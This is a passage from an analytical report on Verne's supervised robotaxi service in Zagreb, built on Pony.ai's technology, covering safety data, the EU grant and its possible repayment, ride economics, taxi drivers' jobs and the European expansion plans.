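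The simple formula above treats crashes as independent. That is mostly true of human drivers' mistakes, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still have a fault that appears only at a certain kind of roadworks. Zagreb has plenty of roadworks. Verne says its cars take closures into account when they plan a route, but it is harder to handle a closure that workers set up an hour ago and nobody has entered into the system.

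Waymo's record shows that driverless cars can be much safer than average drivers in American cities. It is very weak evidence about the safety of Verne's cars in Zagreb, which have different sensors, software and remote staff.

### Pony.ai's record elsewhere

Pony.ai's own cars are a better comparison. By September 2026 they had driven more than 100 million kilometres autonomously, including over 40 million without an operator, according to the press release on the Zagreb test rides. The robotaxi fleet had 2,768 cars at the end of September, according to the third-quarter results, and some have the same equipment as the cars in Zagreb.

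Neither document gives the number of crashes in that distance. Twenty injury crashes in 40 million kilometres would be 0.5 per million, a bit better than the rough estimate for Croatian drivers, while 200 would be 5 per million and clearly worse. Without that number, the distance shows only that authorities in China have let the company operate at scale, which they would probably have stopped after a string of serious accidents.

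The closest thing to a safety figure in the third-quarter results is the price of insurance. After the latest renewal, insuring one of the seventh-generation cars costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the number of crashes, so the lower premium is some evidence of safety. However, a premium also depends on the value of the car, the amount of cover and the distance driven, and an insurer may offer a discount to win a large, fashionable customer. Pony.ai's summary doesn't break the price down.

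Insurance claims would be better evidence of safety than premiums. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with those for human-driven cars, and found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims. Pony.ai's insurers presumably hold similar data for China.

In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car in Fremont, California, hit a road divider and a traffic sign after changing lanes. Nobody was hurt, but the state suspended the company's permit for driverless tests, and the 2022 recall followed. In May 2025, one of the company's robotaxis caught fire at a roadside in Beijing, also without injuries. Two known incidents are too few to estimate a rate for a fleet of this size, and minor crashes in China may go unreported in the news.

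Statisticians sometimes discount evidence from a similar but different setting, and a full Chinese record could be discounted this way for Zagreb. If ten kilometres in China counted as one in Zagreb, the 40 million driverless kilometres would count as 4 million, more than Verne's fleet will drive for years. The factor of ten is a guess, and it should be smaller for hardware faults and larger for mistakes about other road users. Pony.ai could therefore do more to show how safe Verne's cars are by publishing its crash records from China than Verne could by driving in Zagreb for another year.

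### What would settle the question

Pony.ai and other companies have published such data before. California used to require every company testing self-driving cars there to report the distance driven and each time a human had to take over from the system. For 2021, Pony.ai reported 21 takeovers in about 306,000 miles, or one every 23,000 kilometres. Companies interpreted the rule differently, so the figures were poor for ranking them, but anyone could track a single company from year to year.

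For Zagreb, the companies' announcements and statements to the press cover only part of what outsiders would need.

| Data | What outsiders could learn from it | What the companies have given |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, split into supervised and driverless | How often anything happens per kilometre | One rounded total |
| All collisions, whoever caused them | A comparison with human drivers | A claim of none in May, and statements after the two known crashes |
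| Interventions, with simulated outcomes | How the system would do without the operator | "Most" rides had none |
| Requests for remote help | How often the car can't decide by itself | No figure |
| Stops that block traffic | The risk to trams, ambulances and following cars | No figure |
| Software version for each figure | Which results still apply to today's cars | No figure |

The companies also report an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5. This is weak evidence of safety, because a passenger watching a film can enjoy a smooth ride without noticing that the car detected a cyclist half a second late.

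The Croatian police have reported how many cars were involved and how many people were injured in both crashes. California and NHTSA publish regular figures on robotaxis, but no Croatian authority is known to do so. Croatia could start fairly easily, since the government's bill on automated vehicles requires owners to store the data and video from their cars for a time.

An outside check matters as much as the figures. An independent body, such as a university or an insurer, should be able to compare Verne's list of incidents with the raw recordings, at least for a random sample of days. Otherwise, the company alone decides whether a scraped mirror counts as a collision. Verne has good reason to protect passengers' privacy and Pony.ai's trade secrets, but incident counts and short descriptions would not reveal either.

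Interventions and near misses would provide evidence much sooner than crashes. If operators had to take over once every 1,000 kilometres, the 200,000 kilometres driven by September would include about 200 interventions, enough to see whether the rate had halved since April and whether the cars do worse among trams or in fog. However, a system could become smoother in daily traffic without getting better at rare emergencies. Verne wants to sell driverless rides in 2027, when its crash record will still be too short to show how safe the cars are, so the authorities will have to rely on such data, on tests of the car and on Pony.ai's experience in China. Passengers will be able to judge the authorities' decision only if they can see the evidence too.

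## Why did it start in Zagreb, and what did public money pay for?

In 2023 the Croatian state awarded Verne €179.5 million to develop its own car, a two-seater without a steering wheel, which customers still can't ride in. Verne received half of the money in advance and may have to return all of it. The state's authorities will also decide whether Verne may sell driverless rides.

### From Project 3 Mobility to Verne

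Mate Rimac and colleagues from his electric car companies began the project in 2019 as Project 3 Mobility, a name the grant papers still use for the company. The plan was public by March 2021, five years before the first customer ride. Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac is developing urban mobility ecosystem with autonomous electric cars for Zagreb* (2021) valued the project at €450 million, of which about €200 million could come from Croatia's recovery plan. The transport ministry had proposed including the project in the recovery plan.

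Also in 2021, Rimac spoke at his company's campus alongside Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. According to The Recursive, a site that covers the region's technology companies, Rimac promised a fleet of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals on Zagreb's streets by 2024. They were to reach Level 5, the top grade on the SAE scale, meaning they could drive themselves anywhere a human could. Today's commercial robotaxis are Level 4.

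The other two founders also came from the Rimac Group. Marko Pejković became chief executive, and Adriano Mudri, who had designed the group's Nevera supercar, became head of design. The South Korean carmaker Kia was among the owners by 2023, according to SeeNews. In February 2024 the company closed a funding round that brought its private funding to about €100 million. The new investors included TASARU, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, according to *Project 3 Mobility raises €100 million to develop autonomous driving ecosystem* in Robotics and Automation News.

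The company took the name Verne, after the novelist Jules Verne, when it presented its car on 26 June 2024. The car had two seats because most taxi rides carry one or two people, according to the Italian news agency ANSA. Customers would order it with an app, and the fleet would be charged, cleaned and serviced in a central building. The launch in Zagreb was now due in 2026, two years later than Rimac had promised in 2021. At the presentation, the robotaxi ignored Rimac's commands, according to a Hina photo caption in Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026).

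### Someone else's driving system, then someone else's car

According to The Next Web, Verne originally planned to use a driving system from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers. Verne therefore already planned to buy the driving system from another company before Pony.ai was involved. In 2026 it also bought its cars from an outside supplier.

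The companies announced their partnership in March 2026. Pejković said that month that the cars had already been tested in Zagreb for four or five months, so Verne had probably chosen Pony.ai by the autumn of 2025.

Verne probably made the change to save time. Pony.ai already carried customers in driverless cars in China and had a finished car from BAIC that worked with its system. Verne's two-seater was not ready for production, and The Next Web described the Arcfox as a temporary arrangement until it is. Fitting a driving system to a new car requires lengthy work on the position of every sensor and the response of the brakes. Verne could skip most of this work by using a car that already had Pony.ai's system.

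Verne also had a deadline under the recovery plan to start the Zagreb service by the end of March 2026, and it sold its first ride on 8 April. The timing suggests that the deadline influenced the choice of Zagreb, though the company hasn't said so.

Lack of money may have mattered too. When Croatia applied for permission to pay the grant, the company expected to need between €450 million and €550 million for 2023 to 2025. By September 2026 it had raised a little over €140 million from private investors and received €89.7 million of the grant. Unless it also borrowed, it had about €230 million in total, at most about half of what it had expected to need.

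### What the grant was for

The money comes from the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility, a fund the EU set up after the pandemic. The EU pays each country in instalments when it meets agreed milestones and targets. The country passes the money on to companies and public bodies, which have to account for their costs. Verne's project therefore has two sets of conditions, one between the EU and Croatia and one between Croatia and the company.

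EU law normally forbids a government from favouring one company with a subsidy, so Croatia also needed the European Commission's approval, which it received in 2023. The Commission capped the aid at €179,499,215, or 45 to 50 percent of the eligible costs, according to the decision quoted in Lexxion's *A Research Project Based on Collaboration with a Research Organisation*. The Commission published those costs only as a range, but the percentages imply a research budget of about €360 million to €400 million.

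The grant was for research and development up to the prototypes. It could cover staff, equipment, buildings, outside research, and knowledge or patents licensed from other companies. It could not cover the assembly line or the running of a taxi service, though Croatia intended to support some later investments with a separate kind of aid for poorer regions.

To get approval, Croatia had to show that the project would fail without help. It used a standard calculation, net present value:

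NPV = sum over all years *t* of (income − costs in year *t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors demand. At 12 percent, €100 that arrives in ten years is worth about €32 today, so a project with large costs now and income years later needs a lot of income to break even. Project 3 Mobility's investors demanded 10 to 15 percent, but the return projected in the business plan was about 5 percent. The NPV was between minus €200 million and minus €300 million.

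The Croatian authorities also provided evidence that several private equity and venture capital funds had turned the company down. Other investors seemed ready to invest only after the state had paid.

Under the decision, Verne must pay Croatia 60 percent of any operating profit above the business plan's forecast, up to the aid it received plus interest. This rule is separate from the present dispute, in which Verne may have to repay money because the project did not deliver everything.

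### The milestones

The Council of the EU's *Revised Annex to the Council Implementing Decision* (2025) describes the investment as a city transport service using fully autonomous electric vehicles, which Croatia was to develop and put into operation. The European Commission's *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestones and targets* (2026) lists the steps.

| No. | Requirement | Position |
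|---|---|---|
| 120 | New legislation on autonomous driving in force | Croatia amended its laws in 2024 |
| 119 | 60 verification prototypes built and tested, and driving systems tested | Due in early 2025; the Commission judged it met in February 2026 |
| 122 | New urban transport service with fully autonomous electric vehicles | No published decision that it was met |
| 123 | 50,000 free ride vouchers for disabled people | Still open in September 2026 |

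A verification prototype is a car that a company builds to check its design before series production. For each of the 60 prototypes, Croatia sent the Commission an inspection certificate from the Centre for Vehicles of Croatia, a sheet of technical requirements and a test report. The company wrote the requirements and ran the tests. The inspectors certified that it had built each car to its own specification and tested it.

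Officials from two ministries, the metrology office and the vehicle centre also attended a check of the driving systems, and their report is dated 12 December 2025. Croatia asked the EU for the money three days later. The target required Verne to test the driving systems but set no standard for them to meet. The Commission's approval is therefore good evidence that 60 cars exist, but it provides little evidence of how well they drive themselves.

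Some coverage made the company's payment seem far larger than it was. *Robotaxis to Drive on Zagreb’s Roads Next Year?* (Total Croatia News, 2025) reported that Rimac had met the conditions for a payment of €897 million. That was Croatia's entire eighth instalment, which depended on 17 milestones and targets in many fields, including flood protection and pensions. Verne's advance was €89.7 million, and the matching digits are a coincidence.

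### Why €89.7 million may go back

The €89.7 million is half of the maximum grant. SAFU, the Croatian agency that manages EU funding contracts, paid it as an advance, which Verne then had to justify with proof of eligible costs. The project ended on 30 August 2026, and the company had 30 days to submit a final report and claim.

Verne filed on the last day, 29 September, and claimed nothing. tportal's *SAFU potvrdio ključan detalj o Rimčevim robotaksijima* (2026) reported that SAFU had confirmed this to Hina. *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026), from Croatia's public broadcaster HRT, concluded that under SAFU's interpretation Verne would return everything it had received.

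tportal was more careful. It wrote that SAFU first had to review the documents, and that only then would anyone know how much Verne had to repay. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova* (2026) said the same the next day. SAFU may already have accepted some costs from earlier claims, since both HRT and tportal mention the "remaining" part of the advance. In that case a final claim of zero might not settle the whole sum.

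If Verne missed its targets, SAFU can also terminate the contract, in which case Verne has to return what it received, or reduce the grant through a financial correction, according to 24sata's *Safu se oglasio o robotaksijima*. No final decision on the amount is publicly known. This is why Verne still said in October that it was ready to return €89.7 million "if necessary", according to the headline of tportal's *Verne u Zagreb uvodi poptuno autonomnu vožnju* (2026).

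The company had made the same offer on 1 September, a month before it filed the claim. It probably expected SAFU to find that the project had fallen short. When the project ended, every paid ride still had an operator on board, and the first driverless test rides were eleven days away. The company would have struggled to present this as a finished service of fully autonomous vehicles. The paid service also used a car that the grant was not meant to develop.

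IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026) listed the vouchers among the targets still unmet in early September, along with vehicles adapted for disabled passengers and specialised infrastructure. Verne could have handed out 50,000 vouchers quickly, but at its average of 27 rides a day, it would have needed five years to honour them, even if it had carried nobody else.

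It is unclear whether Croatia could spend the returned money on something else. Finance minister Tomislav Ćorić told reporters he was unsure how much room there was to redirect it, because the EU's deadline for completing milestones was 31 August.

If Verne repays the full advance, the grant will have worked like a loan, which is still valuable to a young company. At the 10 to 15 percent return its investors demanded, €89.7 million would have cost about €9 million to €13 million for each year Verne held it. The public would have borne part of that cost, unless the contract also makes Verne pay interest.

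### The critics and the company

The Recursive says many people publicly doubted the project would ever reach the road. The label "fog seller", a local idiom for someone who sells promises, resurfaced online. The site recalls the 2021 promise and the "staggering" grant, and considers the doubts largely justified.

The critics have a good case about the car. Croatia awarded the grant for a Level 5 vehicle, and the Commission approved it partly because the research was supposed to go beyond anything else in the world. Five years after Rimac's promise, customers ride in a Chinese SUV with a Chinese driving system. The Next Web wrote in April that Verne's factory near Zagreb should start building the two-seater in 2026, but the service does not use that car yet.

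As evidence of what it had delivered, Verne said in its September statement that the authorities had verified the prototypes and the tests, and that it had attracted more than €140 million from private investors. It also promised to return all the public money if the authorities find that it missed its targets (Malus, 2026, *Verne*). On the day of the launch, Pejković responded to doubts that the service would ever exist: "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did."

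That is true of the 2024 promise, but not of the 2021 one. It also leaves out how much the service had changed.

| | Announced | What ran by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start in Zagreb | 2024, later 2026 | April 2026 |
| Car | Verne's own two-seater, without steering wheel or pedals | Arcfox SUV with both |
| Driving system | Mobileye | Pony.ai |
| Human on board | None | An operator on paid rides, nobody on test rides |
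| Fleet | 100 cars in 2026, according to Total Croatia News | About ten |
| Disabled passengers | 50,000 free rides, adapted vehicles | Both targets still open in September |

The criticism that Verne bought its technology is weaker than the criticism about the car. Mobileye's system would also have come from outside the company, and a taxi company doesn't have to write its own driving software any more than an airline has to build its own engines. The criticism matters mainly because the state paid for research. If Verne now has to buy Pony.ai's technology, Croatia gets less new knowledge than it was promised.

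Croatia may still keep some of what the grant paid for. The company worked with the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing, and their agreement required them to share the resulting knowledge widely, without patents. The public could judge the grant's value better from a list of what they have published and an account of how Verne spent the advance than from the number of prototypes.

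Ćorić, whose government may have to recover the money, called the idea of autonomous vehicles, a research centre and production "worthy of every possible praise", but said he wasn't familiar with the details of the project. His praise is therefore weak evidence that the project was a good investment.

### Why Zagreb came first

The Next Web found Zagreb a surprising place for such a launch because the best-known European projects were in larger western markets. It attributed the launch there to Verne's years of close discussion with the local authorities, which were made easier by ties to Rimac, one of Croatia's most prominent technology companies.

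The service probably started in Zagreb mainly because Verne was based there, in the city where its founders had built their supercars. Pony.ai had a driving system and Uber had customers, but of the three companies only Verne wanted to own the cars, clean them and negotiate with a European city hall.

Cooperative regulators helped. Croatia also had a financial reason to pass new legislation on autonomous driving, since this was the first milestone of the same investment. The law matters more for the driverless tests than for the April launch, because the supervised cars could most likely run as ordinary taxis.

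Zagreb's size made the launch more manageable but wasn't much of a reason to choose the city. With fewer than a million people, Zagreb is easier than London to map and to serve with ten cars. But Europe has dozens of cities of similar size, and many of them don't have the trams and cobbled lanes that complicate driving in Zagreb.

The role of public money is hardest to judge. According to the Commission's decision, the company would have abandoned the project without aid. That conclusion relied on a business plan supplied by Croatia and the company, both of which wanted the grant approved. The conclusion is still plausible, because investors had previously refused and the company closed its large funding round within a year of the approval. The grant probably kept Verne going long enough to become a useful partner for Pony.ai and Uber.

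A company that only ran Pony.ai's cars would have needed far less than €179.5 million and no research grant. But Croatia could hardly have chosen that option when it planned the project in 2021, because Pony.ai received its first Chinese permit for robotaxis without safety drivers only in 2022.

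## Can fares cover the costs, and what would that mean for taxi drivers?

Verne's fares don't come close to covering its costs. In the first six months passengers paid between €10,000 and €22,000, while running ten cars with operators on board probably cost more than €500,000. A driverless car could cover its own running costs in Zagreb with about 15 paid rides a day, but that would leave little for Verne's offices and engineers. The city's taxi drivers have so far lost too few rides to notice.

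### What passengers have paid

Verne had completed more than 5,000 rides by 13 October, according to SEEbiz's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje* (2026). If every ride had cost the introductory €1.99, fares would have totalled about €10,000, or €8,000 after Croatia's 25 percent VAT.

Some passengers paid more, because rides booked through Uber since 19 August have cost Uber's normal price. The companies haven't published the number of these rides, but an ordinary taxi fare gives an upper limit. Crnjak (2026) used the tax authority's count of taxi receipts to work out what drivers gained from a public transport strike, in *Imamo sve brojke, pogledajte koliko su zagrebački taksisti zaradili*. Drivers issued 31,000 receipts on a normal Monday in September. A week later, with no trams or buses running, they issued 42,000 at an average of €11.50, and their takings rose by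 51 percent. This implies an average fare of about €10.40 on the normal Monday.

If every Verne ride from 19 August on had been booked through Uber at that price, Uber's customers would have taken about 1,450 rides by mid-October, at 27 a day, and paid €15,000. Adding the €7,000 from Verne's own app gives €22,000. The true figure is probably much lower, since people kept using Verne's app.

Verne did not expect the €1.99 fare to cover the cost of a ride. Pejković told AFP in May that the low price was meant to attract users and encourage feedback, and that it would probably rise as the service grew. Verne isn't known to have raised it since. The fare is about a fifth of an ordinary one, so the 4,000 people on the waiting list in May are poor evidence of demand at a normal price. Some of them might otherwise have taken the tram. Uber's records would be more useful, because they should show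 how often customers accept a robotaxi when it costs the same as a car with a driver.

Most of the fleet's 200,000 kilometres were not driven for passenger rides. If a typical ride is 8 kilometres long and the car drives another 4 to reach the customer, 5,000 rides account for only 60,000 kilometres. The other 140,000 would be mostly tests, along with trips to the depot. Dividing Verne's whole budget by the number of rides would therefore greatly exaggerate the cost of carrying a passenger.

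### What a ride costs

Verne hasn't published its costs. This table gives a rough estimate for a car that works 14 hours a day, and every figure in it is an assumption.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | €60,000, spread over five years | €33 a day |
| Cleaning and charging | A little over an hour's work at €15 an hour | €17 a day |
| Insurance | About the same as for a taxi with a driver | €5 a day |
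| Remote staff | One person for ten cars, at €15 an hour | €21 a day |
| Operator, on supervised rides | €15 an hour | €210 a day |
| Energy, tyres and repairs | €0.10 per kilometre, 12 kilometres per ride | €1.20 a ride |

The hourly €15 includes the employer's contributions and paid holidays. The first three rows add up to €55 a day, which Verne has to pay even if nobody orders the car. With *q* rides per car per day and *N* cars per remote worker,

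cost per ride = (55 + operator + 210/*N*) / *q* + 1.20

where the operator costs 210 on supervised rides and nothing on driverless ones.

A €10.40 fare leaves €8.32 after VAT. If Uber keeps a quarter of that, which is also an assumption, Verne gets €6.24. Verne would keep the full €8.32 if the customer booked at the same price in its own app.

| Operator in the car | Rides per car per day | Cars per remote worker | Cost per ride |
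|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.7 (the average so far) | 10 | €107 |
| Yes | 20 | 10 | €15.50 |
| No | 2.7 | 10 | €29 |
| No | 20 | 1 | €14.45 |
| No | 20 | 3 | €7.45 |
| No | 20 | 10 | €5.00 |
| No | 20 | 30 | €4.30 |

To break even, Verne has to remove the operator and fill the cars. With an operator on board, each car would need 57 Uber rides a day, or one every 15 minutes for 14 hours, which no taxi can manage in city traffic. With no operator on board and one remote worker for every ten cars, 15 rides are enough. But a driverless car with only three rides a day would still lose more than €20 per ride.

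Raising the number of cars per remote worker saves the most money at first. If every car needs its own remote worker, a ride costs nearly as much as it does with an operator in the car. Going from one car per worker to ten saves more than €9 a ride, but going from ten to thirty saves only another 70 cents. Verne hasn't said how many cars one person watches. The number is probably low during the tests, and it will depend on how often the cars need help.

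Cheaper equipment would make only a modest difference. The parts for Pony.ai's seventh-generation kit cost 70 percent less than those for the previous one, according to *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In Zagreb, taking another €20,000 off the price of a car would save only 55 cents a ride at 20 rides a day. If Verne's insurer matched the 60 percent discount that Pony.ai's insurers offer in China, Verne would save 15 cents a ride.

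If each car completes 20 rides a day and there is one remote worker for every ten cars, Verne has €1.24 left from each Uber ride. Thirty cars would earn about €270,000 a year, roughly the cost of nine employees. That sum would have to cover the depot's rent, the mapping, the engineers, the managers and Pony.ai's fees. If all customers used Verne's own app and paid the same fare, the company would earn another €455,000 a year, but it would have to find those customers without Uber's help.

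Zagreb alone therefore can't support Verne, even if the driverless service works well, because fares there are too low and thirty cars are too few. Pony.ai seems to see this too. Its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, describe a focus on places with high fares in its plans for other European cities.

Zagreb should have enough demand for the service. Thirty cars giving 20 rides a day each would need 600 of the city's 31,000 daily taxi rides. The current average number of rides per car is poor evidence of how busy the cars would be in an open service, because Verne restricts who can ride and uses the cars for tests much of the time.

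### Pony.ai's results in China

Pony.ai says its cars in Guangzhou already pay for themselves. MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that each seventh-generation car there brought in about 299 yuan (roughly €37) of net revenue a day from about 23 orders. That is about €1.60 per ride, less than Verne's introductory fare. In Shenzhen, daily revenue per car had reached 338 yuan by February 2026, according to Briefly's *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?*.

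The Guangzhou result shows that a robotaxi can attract more than 20 rides a day, at least in a very large city and at a low price. Guangzhou's costs are harder to apply to Zagreb. A driverless car with 20 rides a day would cost about €100 a day under the assumptions above, almost three times what a car in Guangzhou brings in. Part of the gap exists because wages are lower in Guangzhou, the cars don't have to be imported, and hundreds of them can share depots and remote staff. The assumptions for Zagreb may also be too pessimistic.

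Pony.ai's calculation also leaves out the costs of research at headquarters, starting up in new cities and expanding abroad, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). A car can therefore break even in Guangzhou while the company as a whole loses money. For Verne, which is starting up in a new city outside China, the start-up phase and expansion abroad are the main expenses.

Pony.ai's revenue is far below its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $44.6 million and made a gross profit of $7.9 million, but its operating expenses were $76.6 million, according to an article on a Chinese finance site about the fall in its share price (凤凰网财经, *小马智行三季度财报后股价跌约四分之三*, 2026). The net loss was $136 million, but $77 million of this came from securities that had lost value, which is unrelated to taxis. The operating loss of $68.7 million is a better guide to the business, and it was only slightly smaller than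 a year earlier.

Robotaxis accounted for $17.8 million of the revenue. This includes both passengers' fares and partners' payments for cars Pony.ai delivered to them, and the company didn't publish the split. Fares grew by nearly 400 percent over the year, but 虎嗅网 reports that product revenue grew faster than service revenue in the first nine months, mainly because of car deliveries for shared fleets. Pony.ai's income from these deliveries is an expense for a company in Verne's position, which has to earn the money back from passengers.

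Research alone cost Pony.ai $60 million in the quarter. If each robotaxi made a surplus of $10 a day, the company would need about 65,000 of them to pay for it. It had 2,768 at the end of September. Pony.ai could still close the gap, because the same software can drive any number of cars and research costs needn't grow with the fleet. 杨 (2026) noted in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that the company's expenses rose by only about 3 percent over the year while revenue rose by 75 percent. The company still needs many more cars and needs other people to buy most of them.

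### Who gets the money, and who carries the risk

Verne owns the cars, and Uber takes a cut of each ride booked in its app. Pony.ai's results list Zagreb among its joint-fleet projects. 杨 explains that in these projects a partner buys the cars and pays Pony.ai a technology licence fee for as long as they run.

The companies haven't disclosed the percentages or fees for Zagreb, but Verne carries most of the day-to-day risk. If nobody orders a ride, Uber earns nothing but spends very little, while Verne still has to pay its staff and its idle cars lose value. If Pony.ai's licence fee is a share of each fare, Pony.ai would also earn less in a bad month, whereas a fixed fee would leave the loss with Verne. A fixed fee of €25 per car per day would use up the whole surplus from 20 Uber rides.

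Uber is also an investor in Verne, and Pony.ai needs a European success to persuade other buyers. Both might therefore give Verne better terms than they would offer a company elsewhere. If so, a profit in Zagreb would be weak evidence that the same arrangement works in other cities.

For now, investors pay the difference between fares and costs. Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026) reports that Pejković said in October that private capital was funding the driverless project and that Verne had raised more than €150 million. He also announced a much larger funding round to pay for expansion into other cities. Ten supervised cars cost only about €1 million a year under the assumptions above, so losses on rides do not threaten Verne. Developing its own two-seater costs far more, and the company may also have to return its €89.7 million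 grant.

### What taxi drivers stand to lose

The tax receipts give a rough idea of how many people drive taxis in Zagreb. If a full-time driver completes 15 rides a day, 31,000 daily rides require about 2,000 drivers. The real number is probably higher, because many people drive part-time. Fifteen rides bring in about €156, from which the driver or an employer has to cover tax, the app's commission, fuel and the car.

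Many of Croatia's app drivers work for a smaller company rather than under their own contract with Uber or Bolt. The company holds the taxi licence, often provides the car and keeps part of the takings. Croatian labour law has had separate rules for such platform work since 2024. These drivers have little to fall back on if rides become scarce, since they usually own neither the licence nor the car.

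Verne has taken almost no business from taxi drivers so far. Its 27 rides a day amount to less than one for every thousand taxi rides in Zagreb. Even if every Verne passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, a driver with 15 rides a day would lose about one ride every 77 working days.

Thirty busy cars would have about 2 percent of the market and would reduce the same driver's takings by around €3 a day. Nobody could reliably detect a change that small, because rain, concerts and tourist numbers shift demand by more than 2 percent, and the strike shifted it by 36 percent in a single day. With 300 cars, Verne would carry nearly a fifth of all passengers, and drivers would notice. Those who wait at the airport could notice much sooner, because Verne is testing its driverless cars on the airport route, where trips are longer and better paid than most.

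The research firm YipitData estimated that by spring 2025 Waymo, whose fleet is larger than Verne's, had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market in the part of San Francisco where its cars operated. Drivers' incomes there didn't necessarily fall by a quarter, because some of Waymo's passengers wouldn't have taken a car otherwise, and when some drivers quit, the others get more rides. To measure the effect on income properly, researchers would have to compare drivers' hourly earnings, counting the time they spend waiting, with those in similar cities that have no robotaxis.

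In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan, China, asked the authorities to restrict Baidu's robotaxis, which then numbered several hundred, and blamed them for its drivers' falling income. Baidu was selling rides far below the normal taxi fare, so the discounts may have hurt the drivers as much as the automation did. Verne's €1.99 fare would cause the same problem in Zagreb if the company kept it while running hundreds of cars, though it could hardly afford to.

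### Drivers protest in London, but hardly in Zagreb

Drivers and unions in Zagreb have organised no publicly known protest against Verne. They have had little reason to, because the fleet is tiny and each paid ride still has a person behind the wheel. That could change under the city's draft rules, which would allow any number of robotaxis on nearly every street. The rules treat robotaxis as a traffic matter and offer drivers no protection.

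Opposition in London began before anyone had sold a driverless ride there. *U Londonu je počeo rat protiv robotaksija* (Matanović, 2026) describes the resistance of the city's black-cab drivers to Waymo and Wayve, and its headline includes a prediction that the cars will be stuck until Christmas. London's cab drivers have more to lose than most, because they typically spend three or four years memorising the city's streets before they get a licence, and a robotaxi with a good map makes that knowledge nearly useless.

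Uber sells robotaxi rides in Zagreb and backs the company that runs them. *Bili su simbol za izrabljivanje, danas sklapaju pakt sa vozačima* (Fišić, 2026) reports that in the United States, Uber has joined forces with unions to slow robotaxis down. Uber profits from robotaxis that need its app to find customers, but Waymo can also sell rides through its own app. An alliance with drivers helps Uber against competitors like Waymo. Drivers in Zagreb shouldn't expect the same support, because Verne depends on Uber for many of its customers.

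Uber expects self-driving cars and human drivers to work side by side for the foreseeable future, according to The Next Web. Uber has an interest in reassuring drivers, but the strike in Zagreb suggests a good economic reason to believe it. Drivers supplied 11,000 extra rides in one day because more of them went to work or stayed out longer. A robotaxi company could do this only if it kept spare cars, which would cost it money on quiet days. It makes more sense to own enough robotaxis for normal demand and leave the peaks to human drivers. That would preserve some driving jobs, but with less regular hours and income than today.

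### The jobs at Verne

The paid service has created driving jobs for now. To staff ten cars for 14 hours a day, seven days a week, Verne would need about 27 full-time operators. The operator on AFP's ride was a Verne employee, who probably has a steadier income than an app driver. But the company wants to remove these operators as soon as it can, so the jobs will disappear if the project succeeds.

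Other jobs will remain. Annie Duvnjak, who runs Uber's autonomous operations worldwide, says that a commercial service takes much more than a car that can drive itself, including a local team that knows the market, the regulations and how to run a fleet (Malus, 2026, *Zagreb je prvi europski grad u kojem putnici mogu rezervirati autonomno vozilo*).

This team would be much smaller than the workforce it replaces. Thirty ordinary taxis on the road for 14 hours a day would need about 80 drivers. Under the assumptions above, thirty driverless cars would need about eight remote workers and seven people to clean and charge them, plus some technicians and office staff. Some of today's taxi drivers could apply for the remote jobs, which require a professional driver's qualification, but most of the 80 would have to find other work.

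## Can the service spread across Europe on Chinese technology?

Verne needs to expand to other cities, because thirty cars in Zagreb would earn too little to pay for its engineers and offices. Its partners Pony.ai and Uber announced a plan in August to put more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads, but they gave no date and did not name the new cities. The technology could probably work in most of Europe after about a year of preparation in each city. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. The United States has banned new cars with Chinese self-driving software, and the EU is debating how far to restrict Chinese connected cars.

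### Two plans and hardly any named cities

Verne has its own expansion plan. In April it said it was discussing permits with 11 cities in the EU, the UK and the Middle East and considering more than 30 others, according to Tech.eu, which doesn't name the 11. A few weeks earlier, The Next Web (2026) reported that Verne had signed agreements with 11 cities and named the UK and Germany as priority markets. Both reports could be right, since a city can sign a letter of interest long before anyone discusses a permit. But Verne had already used the numbers 11 and 30 when it presented its two-seater in June 2024, so the list doesn't seem to have grown in almost two years.

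Pony.ai and Uber announced the larger plan in August 2026. It covers Zagreb and four more European cities, according to newmobility.news' *Pony.ai and Uber plan over 2,000 robotaxis in Europe* (2026). Tech.eu's *Uber ups robotaxi offensive in Europe, with partnership expansion* (2026) reported that Pony.ai did not disclose the other cities or the timing.

Verne may have no part in those four cities. In the spring, the three companies said Verne would obtain the European approvals for a fleet of "thousands", according to CarSifu's *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber collaborate on robotaxi service*. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that under the August plan, Pony.ai and Uber can pick a different fleet partner for each market. They could choose Verne again, or an established taxi or bus company, so Pony.ai's system could spread across Europe even if Verne stays in Zagreb.

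The local partner would pay for the cars and do much of the paperwork. The Next Web's *Pony.ai and Uber to put more than 2,000 Chinese robotaxis* describes this arrangement as clever for a Chinese company. At €60,000 a car, 2,000 robotaxis would cost €120 million. Verne has raised just over €150 million from private investors since its founding, so it could not buy them all without the new funding round that Pejković has announced.

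Pony.ai's one other foothold in the EU is Luxembourg, where it works with the bus company Emile Weber. Luxembourg gave it a test permit in 2025, but the permit doesn't allow it to sell driverless rides. Pony.ai has also agreed with the carmaker Stellantis to try its system in an electric Peugeot van. newmobility.news calls the system "SAE Level 4-certified", which makes it sound closer to approval than it is, because SAE defines the levels but doesn't certify systems.

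### What the companies have to redo in each city

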